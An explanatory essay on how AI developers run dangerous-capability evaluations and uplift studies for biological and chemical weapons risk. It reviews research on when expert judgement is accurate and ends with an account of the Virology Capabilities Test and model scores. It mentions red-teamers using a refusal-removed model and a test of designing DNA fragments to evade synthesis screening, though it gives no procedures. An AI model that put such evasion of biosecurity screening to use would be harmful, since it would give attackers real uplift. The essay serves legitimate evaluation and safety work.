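# When domain expertise adds value in dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift studies of AI

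## What do experts do in a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests typically cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and some governments run their own, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. Companies consider the results when deciding whether and how to release the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy built on capability thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold back a model.

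Developers mostly write their thresholds in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. "Significantly help" can't be measured directly, so developers ask domain experts (people with advanced training or long practice in the field) to judge what the phrase means in a laboratory and whether a given model meets it.

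### Uplift, and why the comparison group has the internet

A model that can recite a laboratory procedure may add no danger if the same procedure is in a textbook. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already have. An uplift study gives two groups the same task and internet access, gives only one group the model, and compares how well they do.

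Suppose 2 in 100 novices can finish a task with no help, 10 in 100 with a search engine, and 12 in 100 with both a search engine and a model. The model seems to multiply success by six when the comparison group has no help, but it multiplies success by only 1.2 when that group has a search engine. Any real attacker has a search engine, so 1.2 is the figure that matters for the release.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people with ordinary tools. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, H is zero and U is infinite, which they treat as a flag for the closest scrutiny. They favour the ratio because it lets readers compare tasks scored in different units. However, it leaves out the success rates themselves. A rise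 from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give U = 5, and anyone worried about attacks would want to know which had happened. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues also recommend running the model alone on the same task, to find out whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

Many of these studies are small. The human studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) include three with 8, 10 and 153 participants. With ten people, a finding of "no significant uplift" is weak evidence that there is none. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers first choose the smallest uplift that would worry them (fivefold is their example) and then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

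### One evaluation from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a new model and hopes to release it in four months. Its policy requires it to add safeguards if the model could significantly help a biology graduate produce a known dangerous virus. Testing this directly would be unethical, so the company chooses to test with a harmless virus that infects only bacteria and requires some of the same laboratory skills.

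Experts first turn a worry about what a model can do into tasks that people can score. A virologist, for example, writes 200 questions about laboratory troubleshooting with an answer key, a bench task with a harmless virus, and a marking guide for written plans. A second virologist who answers the questions without seeing the key exposes a mistake in it within days. Checking whether a high score goes with a real ability to do harm is much harder, and an error there can survive several releases. Anthropic had for some time used a test in which a model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. In September 2026 it acknowledged that the automatic scoring could reject workable approaches and pass designs that would not produce a working virus, and said it meant to drop the test.

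A model's score on 200 questions means little without a comparison, so the company pays a dozen virologists to answer them too. They are the baseline performers, and their average score is the human baseline, against which the model's score is compared. Marking the answers takes an afternoon. The choice of people and the conditions they worked under can make the baseline misleading, but only a second panel would reveal that, which would take some weeks and more money. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the choices that affect a baseline: whether people have the internet, how long they get, whether they have a reason to try hard, and how expert they are.

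On one virology test, Anthropic uses an expert average of 0.221 as its baseline, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On an RNA sequence design test, Anthropic compared its models with 57 skilled people who had two to three hours each. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimated that each person had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by the cost of labour and computing. If that is right, the comparison may understate the model's ability.

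Red-teamers spend days working directly with a version of the model that has had its refusals removed. They try to take it through the whole task and record where it helped and where it went wrong. Specific complaints are easy to check; for example, if a red-teamer writes that the model overstated a yield tenfold, a colleague can work out the right figure the same day. The overall rating of how much the model helped is harder to check. Anthropic's red-teamers use a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. When three chemists rated Claude Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0.

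One of the three may have misjudged, or they may have tried different scenarios or asked better and worse questions. In its June 2026 system card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic noted that the model helped users more when they had more expertise of their own. A prober's rating therefore depends partly on the prober's expertise as well as the model's capability. Separating the two would require an uplift study on the same tasks, which takes months.

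Our company runs an uplift study with 60 biology graduates who have never worked with viruses. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use the model. They have two days to write a plan for growing the harmless virus, and graders then mark the plans without knowing who had the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early Anthropic trial of roughly this form, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte marked the results against a detailed rubric.

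Two graders can compare marks within a day and see whether they agree, but they can agree and both be wrong. Somebody must follow a highly marked plan in a laboratory to learn whether it works. The company can do that in a few weeks for the harmless virus, but nobody will do it for a weapon.

Even plans for peaceful work often go untested in the real world. Anthropic asked small teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, to devise a defence against an imagined engineered strain of a fungus that attacks rice. In June, Anthropic reported that two of the three teams with generalist biologists had beaten all three teams with plant-disease specialists on scientific quality and feasibility. When it repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Anthropic concludes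 that the model makes up for most of the missing specialist knowledge. Alternatively, the graders may have missed differences on paper that would show up in a rice field. The specialists did catch a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. Without a field test, the exercise cannot show which explanation is right.

Forecasters have to make their predictions before the results are in. The company asks them what share of the graduates will succeed with the model and how much the release would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack. It can check the first forecast against the study's results within months, but it may never be able to check the second. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100, ten years without an attack are likely on either estimate (99% and 90%), so even a decade without one may not settle their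 tenfold disagreement.

Experts also make forecasts that aren't called forecasts. The graders of the rice exercise in June estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Every team had the model, so the estimate could not be checked against the time taken by a team without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a similar figure for Anthropic's November model, 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model.

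OpenAI has found a way to check predictions against a ground truth, meaning a known fact or outcome. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes how the company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked its model for the probability that each experiment would support a stated hypothesis. Because the results already existed, the company could score the predictions immediately. The same questions would work just as well for testing biologists.

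The threshold judge comes last and uses the scores, ratings, marks and forecasts to decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. At Anthropic, in-house specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. If the judge in our invented case wrongly clears the model, the mistake would come to light when investigators trace an attack back to it, perhaps years later. If the judge wrongly finds that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and nothing reveals the mistake.

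Developers can partly remedy this by saying beforehand what result would change the verdict. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting these evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state such conditions and whether they set them in advance. Developers often don't do this. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its November model fell short of the higher biological threshold, but complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have crossed it. The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 also agreed with the company's verdict, but warned that it relied on the subjective judgements of what may have been fewer than ten experts. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May, shortly before it published the June evaluation. In February it had said that ruling out that a model had crossed a different threshold,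 for AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The invented company cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold, so it releases the model with filters that block hazardous biology. Anthropic does much the same. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the current version of Anthropic's policy commits it to a set level of protection once a model reaches its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model in two forms, with strong safeguards for the general public and fewer for approved organisations. An error by the threshold judge does less harm where a developer would apply the safeguards anyway.

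### Four things people mean by expertise

Everyone discussed here counts as an expert, but the word can refer to four different things. Credentials are degrees, posts and years of service. Factual knowledge is what a person can state or recognise correctly. Practical skill is the ability to do the work, and much of it is tacit, meaning that it is learned by doing and hard to put into words. Accuracy of judgement is how often a person's ratings and predictions turn out right.

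Having one of these is only weak evidence of having the others. A doctorate certifies what someone learned about a narrow area at one time. Experts averaged 0.221 on the virology test, which shows that qualified people can do poorly on hard questions in their own broad field.

Knowing the facts also doesn't guarantee practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats laboratory uplift as a test of whether a model can teach skills that people normally acquire through years of practice. The results so far suggest that this is harder than teaching facts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes a study in which 57 novices working on computers were about four times as accurate with models, and a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory that found no significant uplift.

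Practical skill does not ensure accurate judgement either. A virologist who has grown cells for twenty years has had constant feedback on that work, but probably none on predicting whether a biology graduate with a chatbot could do it, as a forecaster or threshold judge must. Developers, though, tend to describe their panels by credentials ("PhD-level biologists", "PhD chemists").

There are also alternatives to an expert's judgement. A careful outsider with the rubric and a week to read might mark the plans as well as the virologist does. A trained forecaster with a proven record might predict the study's result better. The company could also replace opinions with a laboratory trial of sixty graduates and count how many succeed, but this would take months and a lot of money. Whether the expert does better than these alternatives varies by role and field, and depends largely on whether the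 expert's work has provided prompt and accurate feedback on past mistakes.

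## Which features of a task make expert judgement accurate?

Whether experience makes experts accurate depends largely on the kind of task they do. Psychologists disagreed for decades about how far to trust professional judgement. Some kept finding experts whom a simple formula could outperform, while others kept finding experts who were right before they could say why. In 2009 a leading figure from each side, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, wrote about the dispute together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They had expected to disagree on many points but found that they mostly agreed. They had spent their careers studying experts who did different kinds of task.

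### Formulas that beat clinicians, and nurses who beat blood tests

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing human forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the forecasters were clinical psychologists, who predicted outcomes such as success at college and whether patients would become violent. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. A review in 2000 covered 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the human did better in 8.

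Inconsistency is one reason that experts judge less accurately than formulas. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to say, from personality test scores, which patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He then fitted a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements and tested both on new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it gave the same answer every time it received the same scores.

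In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching a candidate in field tests and an interview, he felt sure he could predict how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and later named this feeling the illusion of validity.

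Klein and his colleagues studied fire commanders, who have to decide in seconds what to do about a burning building. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the action, and they moved on to another option only if no change would fix it. This worked because they could draw on more than ten years of experience with real and imagined fires.

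Researchers in Klein's tradition also studied nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. The researchers went through particular cases with them and compiled a list of the signs they had used. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training course.

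The two sides also judged experts by different standards. Klein's colleagues often identified experts by asking their peers, and compared them with less capable practitioners. Meehl's followers compared experts with the best formula they could build. A clinician can easily meet one standard and fail the other. A company choosing between virologists and students to mark plans needs to know whether the virologists mark better than the students. If the alternative is an automatic scoring program, it needs to know whether the virologists mark better than the program.

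### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein use the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, which brings the answer to mind. A small child recognises a dog in the same way, without being able to list the features of dogs.

If intuition is recognition, it depends on signs that the expert can observe and that reliably accompany the outcome. Kahneman and Klein call this cue validity, and it is their first requirement. A building about to collapse very probably gives some warning, as does a baby with an infection. A share about to rise probably does not, because traders would already have acted on any public sign and moved the price. Valid cues can still leave the outcome uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, for example,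 but the better bets still win more often over an evening.

The expert must also have had a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. How much practice is needed depends on the task. Chess masters may need 10,000 hours, while a child needs far less to learn to tell dogs from cats.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert has met these requirements. A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one, since both just come to mind. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak or repetitive. A red-teamer who gets five fluent answers from a model, all recommending the same method, may become more confident that the method would work without learning anything new about it. Klein did find that some professionals, such as weather forecasters and engineers, know their limits and often refuse to give opinions outside their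 area. They work with standard methods and clear feedback, and they face consequences when they are wrong.

Feedback can also be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked", as opposed to "kind" ones, where feedback is prompt and accurate. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to be good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. He had plenty of experience and got quick, unambiguous results, but each success increased his false confidence in his ability to predict the disease.

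Wicked environments, in which feedback is missing or misleading, do more damage than most when acting on a judgement changes the outcome that would test it. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) repeats the example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. When they tip badly, the waiter concludes that the guess was right, but could only test it by serving some of them well. An expert who judges that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold has the same problem if the developer responds by adding safeguards. If no harm follows, the expert can't tell whether the safeguards prevented it or the judgement was wrong.

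Accurate feedback doesn't improve the judgement of people who ignore it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands in a working week, but in one study they were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up. The researchers thought the dealers had no reason to pay attention. Trainee life insurance underwriters do pay attention, but to how closely they agree with senior underwriters, because that is how their firms assess them. A mistake may take 20 years to show up as an early death, so trainees can learn to agree with colleagues who are themselves inaccurate.

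### The professions where experts do well

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already attributed the dispute over expert judgement to differences in which experts researchers studied. Researchers on decision-making had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists, who tended to admire experts, had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the objects of study are stable. Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

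He then looked for features of the work that separated the two lists:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
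| the task repeats | each case is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem splits into parts | the problem does not split |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

These features usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. Soil is static, has no motives, and can be analysed in a laboratory. A psychiatric patient differs on all three counts, so comparing soil judges with psychiatrists cannot show which difference makes psychiatrists less accurate.

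Experts can be skilled at tasks that involve constant change or human behaviour. Fires and weather change constantly, yet fire commanders and weather forecasters are often very good at judging them. Poker players have to read other people's behaviour, and Kahneman and Klein still count poker as a game with valid cues. When change and human behaviour do reduce accuracy, it is probably because they make outcomes less predictable and feedback harder to get.

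Shanteau also says that competence depends on five things: the task, knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, the cognitive skills needed for hard decisions, and good decision strategies. So even when a task gives experts the opportunity to become accurate, some will fail to.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think most professionals have it. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a firm but much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company's products will sell but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

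*Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that many accounting tasks are unlikely to provide enough learning for expert performance. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, conclude that researchers should assess expertise one task at a time. Skill at a task may even interfere with judging it. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found evidence that high performers can be less accurate judges of beginners in a competition.

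Both experts and the people who hire them can easily miss fractionated expertise. Kahneman thinks it partly explains the illusion of validity. Professionals regularly get proof that they are good at short-term, everyday judgements. Feedback on their long-term judgements is scarce, late and open to interpretation, so they carry over the confidence they earned on the short-term ones.

### Why weather forecasters do so well

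In 1994 Fergus Bolger and George Wright reviewed studies of expert judgement and found good performance in six and poor performance in nine. They attributed the difference to two properties of the task, ecological validity and learnability. Ecological validity is high when the question falls within the expert's professional experience and asks for an answer in familiar units, though other psychologists use the term for the reliability of cues. Learnability is the extent to which the task provides the data and feedback needed to learn good judgement. They proposed that experts do well only if both are high, and otherwise will probably do no better than novices.

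The rule fits the 15 studies, but Bolger and Wright arrived at it by interpreting those same studies, so it needs support from elsewhere. Weather forecasting, which Wright and colleagues treat as close to ideal, provides some. Forecasters in the United States have a great deal of information, including the output of statistical models. They forecast in many different conditions, soon get detailed feedback, and routinely state probabilities. Their predictions can't change the weather, so they don't have the waiter's problem. People also use the forecasts and complain about bad ones, which gives forecasters a reason to care about accuracy.

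Weather forecasters have excellent calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities closely match how often the events happen. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it rains on 70 of them. A 1985 comparison found that official human forecasts were more accurate than the best statistical techniques of the time for some types of weather. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that forecasters largely agreed with one another. The forecasters were more accurate than a computer model in operational use, but only as accurate as a simple linear regression. So even in close to ideal conditions, an expert's advantage over a formula can be small or absent.

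The units in which experts answer can matter as much as the subject. In an experiment by Wright and others, 36 students forecast events such as whether the pound would fall below a dollar. With the same knowledge, 29 of the students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. A chemist who rates a model's help from 0 to 4, or a biologist who puts a yearly probability on an attack, is answering in units they don't use at work.

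### The lens model

The lens model expresses these ideas mathematically. It goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, and Ledyard Tucker published the equation in its usual form in 1964. In a typical study, an expert judges many cases from the same set of cues, and the researchers know how each case turned out. In one example, physicians rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from patients' biopsy slides, and the researcher compared the ratings with how many months each patient survived.

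The researcher then fits two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcomes (here, survival) and the other predicts the expert's judgements. Each formula gives every cue a weight and adds up the results. The equation is

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

and its symbols mean the following:

- r is accuracy, measured as the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcomes. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.
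- Re is the predictability of the environment. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the formula fitted to them.
- Rs is the expert's consistency. It is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the predictions of the formula that imitates the expert.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the expert gives weight to the cues that really matter.
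- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the expert knows something useful that neither formula captures, such as a cue nobody recorded or a pattern that isn't linear.

Suppose C is 0 and an expert has learned the cues well, with G = 0.9 and Rs = 0.8. In an environment where Re is 0.9, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. Where Re is 0.3, it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.22. The same expert, working just as carefully, is a third as accurate in the second environment.

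The equation also explains Goldberg's result. A formula that imitates the expert is perfectly consistent, so Rs rises from 0.8 to 1. Without any new knowledge, this raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.81 in the predictable environment, but only from 0.22 to 0.27 in the unpredictable one.

If the expert also notices something that nobody recorded, so that C is 0.2, accuracy rises by about 0.05 in the predictable environment and 0.11 in the unpredictable one. The total in the unpredictable environment is then 0.33, which is higher than the 0.3 that the best linear formula could achieve with the recorded cues. Unrecorded knowledge therefore adds the most accuracy where the recorded cues are weakest.

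Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected typical values from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. The journal version of 2008 used a slightly different set, 249 tasks from 86 papers, and also found fairly high accuracy on average. The averages in the earlier version were:

| | All tasks | Tasks with novices | Tasks with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 259 | 200 | 27 |
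| Accuracy, r | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Matching, G | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Predictability, Re | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Consistency, Rs | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Unmodelled knowledge, C | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The novices appear slightly more accurate than the experts, but the difference is not statistically significant and the two groups faced different tasks. Most of the studies were laboratory exercises, many with only two or three cues. After allowing for differences in Re and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but neither weighted the cues better nor judged more accurately overall.

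The high value of C suggests that experts used information missing from the researchers' formulas. Replacing novices with formulas that imitated them would have raised accuracy by 0.11 on average. For experts the gain was only 0.01, because the loss of their extra knowledge nearly cancelled the benefit of greater consistency. In tasks with more than three cues, people also did better when they had to find and read the cues themselves (0.62) than when the experimenter gave them the values (0.46). Virologists may therefore judge a model's answers less accurately from a tidy summary than from the answers themselves.

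Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, excluded studies that gave people feedback during the experiment, because professionals often get none. Average accuracy across the remaining 49 tasks was 0.39, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.50 in business. Correcting for measurement error raised the overall average to 0.45. Before that correction, experts scored 0.37 and students 0.40. Experts did much better than students in education and worse in business, though each of these comparisons involved only a handful of tasks.

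### Can anyone measure cue validity before seeing how experts perform?

The theory would explain nothing if researchers judged an environment's predictability only by how well experts did in it. Kahneman and Klein come close to doing this when they discuss Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experts predicted long-term events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They admit that the result was not obvious beforehand, and they take the experts' consistent failure as a sign that the task is impossible. But the experts might have failed because they never learned to use cues that were available.

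Researchers can calculate Re, the lens model's measure of task predictability, before asking any expert for a judgement, because it depends only on cues and outcomes. Stewart and colleagues found that task predictability was an excellent indicator of how accurate weather forecasts were, and that differences between tasks mattered much more than differences between forecasters.

However, predictability isn't enough for accurate judgement. In the four tasks that Kaufmann and colleagues found for expert psychologists, predictability (Re) averaged 0.80 and the experts' consistency averaged 0.85, but their accuracy was only 0.10. Matching was only 0.17, so the experts were consistently giving weight to the wrong things. Four tasks is a small sample, but the theory predicts this result if the psychologists never received feedback that could correct them. To avoid the same circular reasoning, researchers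 would have to measure the feedback separately, by recording how many outcomes the experts had seen, how soon they had seen them, and whether their own actions had affected those outcomes.

Re also depends on the cues researchers choose. Before anyone interviewed the neonatal nurses, a researcher who used only the published signs of infection would have left out some of the nurses' best cues and probably underestimated Re. Estimating Re also requires many known outcomes, and there are very few for biological attacks. The best substitute for a measurement is an argument about how the world works, like the one about share prices. Such an argument does not depend on how experts perform, but it is much less precise.

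Evidence is mixed on Kahneman and Klein's claim that real skill cannot develop in an irregular environment. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, predictability had no correlation with matching (−0.01) and almost none with consistency (0.08). People weighted weak cues about as well as strong ones. This suggests that low predictability limits accuracy but doesn't prevent learning. In field studies, however, people were more consistent where outcomes were more predictable (a correlation of 0.52), which fits Kahneman and Klein's claim better. The field studies are probably the better guide for professionals, who learn their jobs over much longer than a laboratory session.

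The evidence on feedback also only partly supports the theory. In the learning experiments, accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that telling people the outcomes helped them improve, but telling them how the cues relate to the outcome did help. When many weak cues are involved, people can't tell from one bad result which cue they misread. These experiments don't rule out that forecasters learn from years of daily results, because 100 trials is very few compared with a career. But the contrast between the two kinds of feedback suggests that a grader who hears which step of a plan failed in the laboratory will learn more than one who hears only that the plan failed.

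### Does the theory apply to slow reasoning?

Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but much of the work in an AI evaluation is slow. A grader may spend hours assessing a plan against a marking guide, and a threshold judge may spend weeks reviewing the evidence.

Cue validity, or how well the available information predicts the outcome, matters just as much when experts have time to deliberate. Thinking for longer doesn't help if the information is unrelated to the outcome. Long-term political forecasters can take as long as they like, yet Tetlock's experts were no more accurate than newspaper readers.

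Careful reasoning can also make a judgement more orderly without making it more accurate. A common technique is to break a hard probability into easier ones and multiply them. This gives the exact probability of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards (4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.0045), which few people could guess. For real events, someone has to estimate each part. When Wright and others tested the technique on forecasts, the recombined probabilities were no better calibrated than those that people gave directly. The arithmetic made the answers consistent with one another, but it couldn't correct the estimates that went in. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* makes the same point with an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars without predicting anything accurately.

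Personal feedback is less essential, though. In 1969, in their first study together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked trained statisticians how many people various experiments would need. Two of the statisticians had written statistics textbooks. The group relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the rules that would have given them better answers. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate instead. A statistician can trust that calculation without having chosen hundreds of sample sizes and seen the results, because other people have already established that the method works.

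Mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of good performers for a related reason. A colleague can check a proof line by line without waiting for an outcome. A colleague can also check a red-teamer's specific complaints, such as that a model gave the wrong yield. An overall rating of how much a model helps can't be checked this way, so only the red-teamer's record on similar judgements could show how much to trust it. Slow reasoning needs either a method that someone has tested or steps that someone else can check. Without either, it depends on intuition at each step, so the requirements for accurate intuition apply to it too.

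### Questions to ask about any expert judgement

Wright and colleagues recommend examining the task before asking anyone for a probability. If experts have no way to learn from the task and there is no outcome to check their answers against, they say, an analyst can only make sure that an expert's answers are consistent with one another. Several of the questions below are theirs, and the others follow from the research on fractionated expertise, units and formulas.

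1. What exactly must the expert judge, and has this person judged the same thing before? Growing a virus and predicting whether a student could grow it are different tasks.
2. What would show that the judgement was wrong, and will anyone be in a position to see it?
3. Which signs can the expert observe, and what reason is there to think that they go with the outcome? The expert's confidence is not a reason.
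4. How often has this person found out whether such a judgement was right, and how long did it take? Agreement from colleagues doesn't count.
5. Could acting on the judgement have changed the outcome or hidden it, as with the typhoid doctor and the waiter?
6. Does the expert normally answer in these units, whether they are probabilities, marks or a scale from 0 to 4?
7. If the expert reasoned slowly, has anyone tested the method, or can a colleague check the steps?
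8. How well would a careful layperson or a simple formula do on the same cases?

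## Can biologists check a model's laboratory advice?

Biologists find out whether their experiments worked, so they should be better than most experts at judging advice about laboratory work. Evaluators rely on them to write questions, take tests to provide a human baseline, and check models' answers. The best-documented case is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts averaged 0.221 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Models overtook the typical expert on this test in 2024, so it's unclear how much a biologist can still check.

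### How virologists wrote the test and agreed on the answers

SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, built the test with the Center for AI Safety to find out whether a model can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. Much of the knowledge a virologist needs to fix an experiment is tacit and passed on in lab meetings and corridors. Each question describes a laboratory problem, usually with a picture, and the test-taker has to find the cause or choose the next step. The questions cover standard laboratory methods, and SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

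SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Other virologists reviewed and edited the questions, with neither side knowing the other's identity. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the number of virologists as 57, perhaps because it counts only those whose questions were kept. The test has since changed, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the full version.

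Reviewers decided which answers went into the answer key. A question's writer may have seen in the lab what solved the problem, but the reviewers could rely only on their own knowledge. SecureBio describes the key as the consensus of a few virologists on each question. A model would therefore be marked right for repeating a widely held mistake and wrong for giving a correct answer that contradicts the consensus.

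### Why experts scored only 22%

For the baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in their stated areas of expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except a language model or a colleague.

The marking is much of the reason experts averaged only 22% on questions in their own specialities. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the person has to pick out all the true ones and no others. If there are seven statements and someone judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of getting the mark is p⁷. On that assumption, a virologist who scores 22% is judging about 81% of statements correctly, and a score of 58% corresponds to about 93%. Pure guessing would score under 1%.

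The ban on consulting colleagues also affects the experts' scores. In SecureBio's own account of laboratory work, researchers take a failed experiment to several people who know the technique, some of whom have used it for twenty years. If three virologists, each right 81% of the time, voted on every statement and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time and would score about 49% on the test. Real colleagues have read the same papers and share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records that in March 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for a study of how a group of experts does on the test.

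SecureBio explains the models' success in a similar way. Individual virologists were worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus, while models have learned from the papers, patents and forum posts of many specialists. On this view, a model's score is closer to a crowd's than to one person's, so a single virologist's score is the wrong comparison.

### How far ahead the models are

| Who took the test | Score | Share of virologists beaten |
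|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 55% | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 59% | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | 58% | not reported |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. The differences between the three 2026 models mean little, because Anthropic recently changed how it runs the test, and Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 under the old method.

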